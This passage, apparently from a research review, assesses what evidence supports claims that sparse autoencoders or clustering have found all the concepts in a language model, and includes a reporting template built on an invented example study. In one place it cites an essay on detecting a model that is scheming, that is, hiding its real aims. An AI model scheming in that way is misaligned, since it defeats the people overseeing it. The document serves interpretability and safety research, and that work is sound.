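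Neither approach can count concepts that the method can't represent. For instance, a TopK SAE without offsets can't separate concepts that differ only in their distance from the origin along one direction. No run would find these concepts in any document, so a model with 50,000 of them could give the same overlap and the same number of single-document concepts as a model with none. Comparing an SAE with another kind of method, such as clustering, might reveal some of them, but the estimate would still leave out concepts that neither method can represent.

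## What to show before claiming completeness

Nobody can yet count the concepts in a language model, so researchers who claim that a list is complete have to support the claim with narrower results. How much evidence they need depends on what they claim about the concepts that aren't on the list.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Control | Result that would refute it |
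|---|---|---|---|
| The method found these concepts | Each label predicts on new text when its latent or cluster is active, even among close counterexamples | The same search in a random dictionary of the same size | The label fits neighbouring entries equally well, or the random dictionary does about as well |
| The list accounts for most activations | For clusters, the share assigned by a method that can leave activations out, counting filtered tokens as unassigned. For SAEs, the variance explained outside the first principal component | Other cluster settings, or an SAE with random directions | The share drops below half with other reasonable settings, or the random SAE explains about as much |
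| The list preserves the model's output | Increase in loss and KL divergence, on average and on the worst tokens | Equally many random directions | The random directions do about as well, or predictions fail on some type of text |
| The method found most of a stated list | A list and matching rule fixed in advance, evidence that the model represents each item, and separate recall for common and rare items | The same search in a random dictionary | Recall is below half |
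| The method found nearly all concepts of a stated kind | High recall on a random sample of that kind, including rare ones, and a search with a different type of method | Artificial data with known concepts of that kind | New runs or other methods keep finding concepts that the list lacks |
| The model lacks a given concept | Classifiers trained on labelled examples fail at every layer, and the model fails behavioural tests for the concept | The same tests detect a similar, equally rare concept that the model has | Any of these tests detects the concept |

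The order reflects how much evidence each claim needs, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, in the exclusive-or model with ten concepts, a list of nine contains most of them but doesn't preserve the output.

The first claim is about whether a latent responds to the right things, and the fourth and fifth are about whether the method finds the right latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 critique, separates the probability that a concept is relevant when its latent is active from the probability that the SAE finds a concept if it is important. It argues that Anthropic tested only the first probability, and asks whether SAEs can find concepts that researchers name in advance. By its count, only 7 of 22 safety-related latents in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a counterpart in the largest. But the count used published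 examples, and a commenter was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would find more.

The fourth and fifth claims need a numerical threshold. The fourth requires finding more than half of the list, and the search for London boroughs met this by finding 19 of 32. For the fifth, if "nearly all" means at least 95%, a random sample in which the method finds every concept must contain at least 59 concepts to give 95% confidence, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. If the method misses one, the sample must contain at least 93.

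For the third claim, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proposes measuring how well the best possible decoder could recover the model's original outputs from the concept scores. The result then reflects the information in the list of concepts rather than the quality of one particular decoder. It also makes the random control more important, because enough random directions preserve all the information in an activation.

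A list alone can never support the last claim. Even if a classifier of the kind Schwalbe describes fails to detect a concept, it might still be present in another form. Researchers can usually say only that their tests detected a similar concept but not this one.

Parts of the table come from published proposals, including the label tests, the random dictionaries and the correction for the first principal component. The scale as a whole, the refuting results and the requirements for the last two claims are inferences from the evidence on clustering and SAEs. No research group appears to have adopted a standard for claims about whole lists.

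### A published rubric for single latents

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four questions about SAEs. Recoverability is whether a method finds a known structure. Interpretability is whether a description makes correct and specific predictions. Faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies computations that the model really uses, and utility is whether the SAE helps with a task. Their rubric grades the evidence for four kinds of claim:

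| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label describes a latent | It fits selected texts that activate the latent | It predicts activity on new texts with and without the concept | It also handles close counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
| A latent predicts an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalization and calibration, equal supervision for the baseline, and checks for confounding and leaked data |
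| A latent has a role in the model's computation | Latents are active together, or an edit without good controls changes the output | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Controls for reconstruction error, tests on counterfactual texts, and tests of alternative pathways |
| A latent can control behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

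The grades apply to a specific claim in a specific setting, so a paper can have strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate the questions because success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. In their small example, an edit works but identifies the wrong mechanism. A model's output is the sum of the second and third numbers in its activation. Input A produces the activation $(2, 0, 1)$ and input B produces $(0, 0, 0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes from the third number.

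Suppose researchers believe that the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ represents the difference. They copy A's component along $v$ into B's activation:

$$x'_B = x_B + v\,\big(v \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big) = (1, 1, 0)$$

The output for B changes from 0 to 1, as they predicted. But the edit took information from the first number, which the output ignores, and put it in the second, which is normally zero for both inputs. A list could therefore contain $v$, pass the editing test and still lack the direction that the model uses.

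The rubric is a good basis for the first claim on the scale, but it has no row for claims about a whole list. Even the strongest evidence for a thousand latents doesn't show how many concepts are missing.

### Agreement between runs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report how well SAEs from different training runs agree. When the runs disagree, they say, a finding may depend on the random seed, and people have to label the latents again after every run. Agreement also matters when the training data is private. Outsiders can't check the explanations against that data, but they can have more confidence in a latent that appears in every run than in one that appears once.

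Like Paulo and Belrose, they pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one. For dictionaries with $m$ latents, whose directions are $d_i$ and $d'_i$, their measure is the average similarity under the best pairing $\sigma$:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|d_i \cdot d'_{\sigma(i)}|}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert}$$

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs on Pythia-160M, which doesn't mean that the runs shared 80% of their latents. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement over three runs, so 0.80 is a better guide to achievable agreement than to typical agreement.

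The average hides a large difference between common and rare latents:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

For this reason, Song and colleagues recommend reporting agreement by frequency. They accept a single run for early exploration but want evidence of stability for claims about causes or safety. Their proposal is reasonable for any study that names individual latents, especially since similar latents tended to have similar explanations.

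Their experiments with artificial data show why agreement between runs is not evidence of completeness. In one, an SAE had 80 latents for 800 true concepts. Its average match with the true concepts was 0.75, and agreement between runs was 0.60. The first score covers only the 80 concepts paired with a latent, not the other 720. If every run found the same 80 concepts perfectly, both scores would be 1, but recall would be 10%.

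Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from every run. In another experiment, the number of latents for a group of concepts grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another got about 25 times as many. Different runs can also merge the same concepts into one latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every text about thunder also mentioned lightning in the same place, all the runs might learn one latent for both and agree perfectly.

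Low agreement doesn't rule out completeness either. With 160 latents for 80 concepts, the average match with the true concepts was 0.95, but agreement was 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that a dictionary with spare latents can represent the same concept in several equally good ways. They call agreement a prerequisite for a canonical list, and it is one if the list must be unique. But a method can apparently find nearly every concept without finding the same latents each time.

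### Should completeness be the goal?

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues for trying to understand neural networks fully. Full understanding could help distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model might be scheming (hiding its real aims). It is also more likely to carry over to future systems than a technique that works for unknown reasons. The essay doesn't define full understanding precisely, but it suggests demanding tests, such as replacing activations with values predicted from their explanations. Every current method scores zero on the strongest tests its author can think of, so the essay proposes working towards them gradually and using weaker tests in the meantime.

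A commenter replied that the goal is unattainable because answering every question about a model perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it, and models contain too much detail for that. The commenter sees little reason to call the goal ambitious if the aim is only to give more reliable answers. The two agree on much of the practical research, and the commenter wants most of the ambitious projects to continue.

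Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs can be useful without a complete list of concepts. They distinguish between acting on a concept someone has already chosen and discovering which concept answers a question. For example, researchers might use an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. They can then label the headlines for that subject directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, which can reveal whether the latent was unreliable.

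One study used SAEs to find which properties of chatbot answers predict human preferences. It found that raters often favoured toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasized environmental sustainability. Neither finding depends on having a complete list of concepts. But if concepts are missing, researchers will overlook some patterns, and failing to find a pattern is weak evidence that none exists.

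Other researchers judge SAEs by how well they perform on tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) argue that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so an improvement on a practical task would be useful alternative evidence. They tested classifiers with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, classifiers built on SAE latents did not outperform those built on the original activations in any of these settings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later deprioritized SAE research, partly because its own results on such tasks were disappointing.

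In an online discussion of that decision, one participant took the large gap between SAEs and ordinary classifiers as a sign that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed. He expected that even a perfect decomposition might not produce better classifiers, because these experiments test whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on only a few concepts. Marks has the better argument about completeness, since a decomposition can do poorly on a task for reasons other than missing concepts. Good performance doesn't show completeness either, because a task may need only a few of the concepts.

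Marks also doubts that an exhaustive account would be much more valuable than an approximate one. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful. But he accepts that SAEs have fallen short for people who hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

### Which safety uses need completeness

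Much of the disagreement is about what people want to do with the list. The requirements below are inferences, except for the first row, which Peng, Movva and colleagues argue for.

| Use | What has to be complete |
|---|---|
| Finding unexpected problems in an audit | Nothing, if researchers check each finding separately |
| Explaining one output | The account of what influenced that output |
| Monitoring for a known danger | The full range of that concept, in every form that matters |
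| Removing a known concept | Every representation of it that the model can still use |
| Certifying that a model has no dangerous concepts | The list of concepts at every layer, with correct labels |

For monitoring, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a classifier trained directly on the activations. For controlling a model's output, they suggest comparing SAEs with directions taken directly from the activations. In one benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, directions taken from the activations scored 84.5 and SAE directions scored 42.3, though the two methods used different layers.

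Certification is the most demanding use, and even a complete list of concepts may not be enough for it. A model could combine individually harmless concepts, such as chemicals and quantities, into a dangerous plan, so researchers would also have to understand how the model uses its concepts together.

Marks estimates that about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to tell whether a model's answer is based on its own estimate of what is correct or on its prediction of what a person would consider correct. Telling these apart would require a good account of the two mechanisms, but not of every concept in the model.

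### A reporting template

Two recent proposals would make interpretability claims easier to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines that set minimum practices, and for researchers to estimate the added uncertainty when they can't follow them. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls for researchers to state the assumptions under which their experiments support a causal conclusion. Researchers who claim completeness should also report what they searched and what they left out.

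The template below is inferred from the evidence, but some entries follow published proposals. The example is an invented study in which researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 latents, clustered activations from the same layer, and wrote, "We identified the model's concepts."

| Item | Invented study | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Residual stream at layer 16 of 32 | Inference |
| Corpus | 500 million tokens of English web text for the SAE, with 100,000 sampled for clustering | Inference |
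| Exclusions | The first token of each document, and everything after the 1,024th | Inference |
| Labels tested | 164 of 200 random latents had labels that predicted their activity on new text, including close counterexamples | Published: Lamsiyah and colleagues |
| Unassigned share | 52% of the sampled activations, or 47–58% with other settings | Inference |
| Residual clusters | 40 of 310, containing 5% of the sampled activations | Inference |
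| Error | 18% of the variance unexplained, or 24% outside the first principal component | Published: Delisle and Tan |
| Loss | Rises from 2.10 to 2.31, with a KL divergence of 0.24 | Published: Gurnee, for the KL divergence |
| Recall | 139 of 195 countries: 92 of the 98 most often mentioned and 47 of the other 97. A random dictionary matched 3 | Inference |
| Run overlap | PW-MCC of 0.71 over five runs, from 0.48 for the rarest latents to 0.92 for the most common | Published: Song and colleagues |
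| Untested kinds of concept | Concepts specific to other languages, code or long documents, curved concepts, and plans or intentions | Inference |

The last row should separate concepts that researchers looked for but didn't find from concepts they never looked for. In their register of studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues use separate labels for results they did not extract, results that a study explicitly did not evaluate, and results that don't apply, none of which counts as a negative result.

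These figures support the first claim on the scale for about 82% of the latents, with a 95% interval of 76% to 87%. The SAE may have found fewer than 13,400 concepts, because several latents may represent the same one. About half of the activations are unassigned, so the clusters don't account for most of them. The SAE explains most of the variance, but using its reconstruction lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth, so it doesn't fully preserve the output.

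The study also found most of a stated list, provided that a classifier confirms that the model represents the countries at this layer. To claim nearly all of them, at a threshold of 95%, it would need to find 186, which is 47 more than it did. Nothing in the study could show that the model lacks a concept. A supported version of the authors' sentence would be:

> We tested our SAE at layer 16 on English web text. It had latents for 139 of 195 countries, and about 82% of its latents had labels that predicted their activity on new text. Its reconstruction lost information that the model uses. We did not test other layers, other languages or concepts such as plans.
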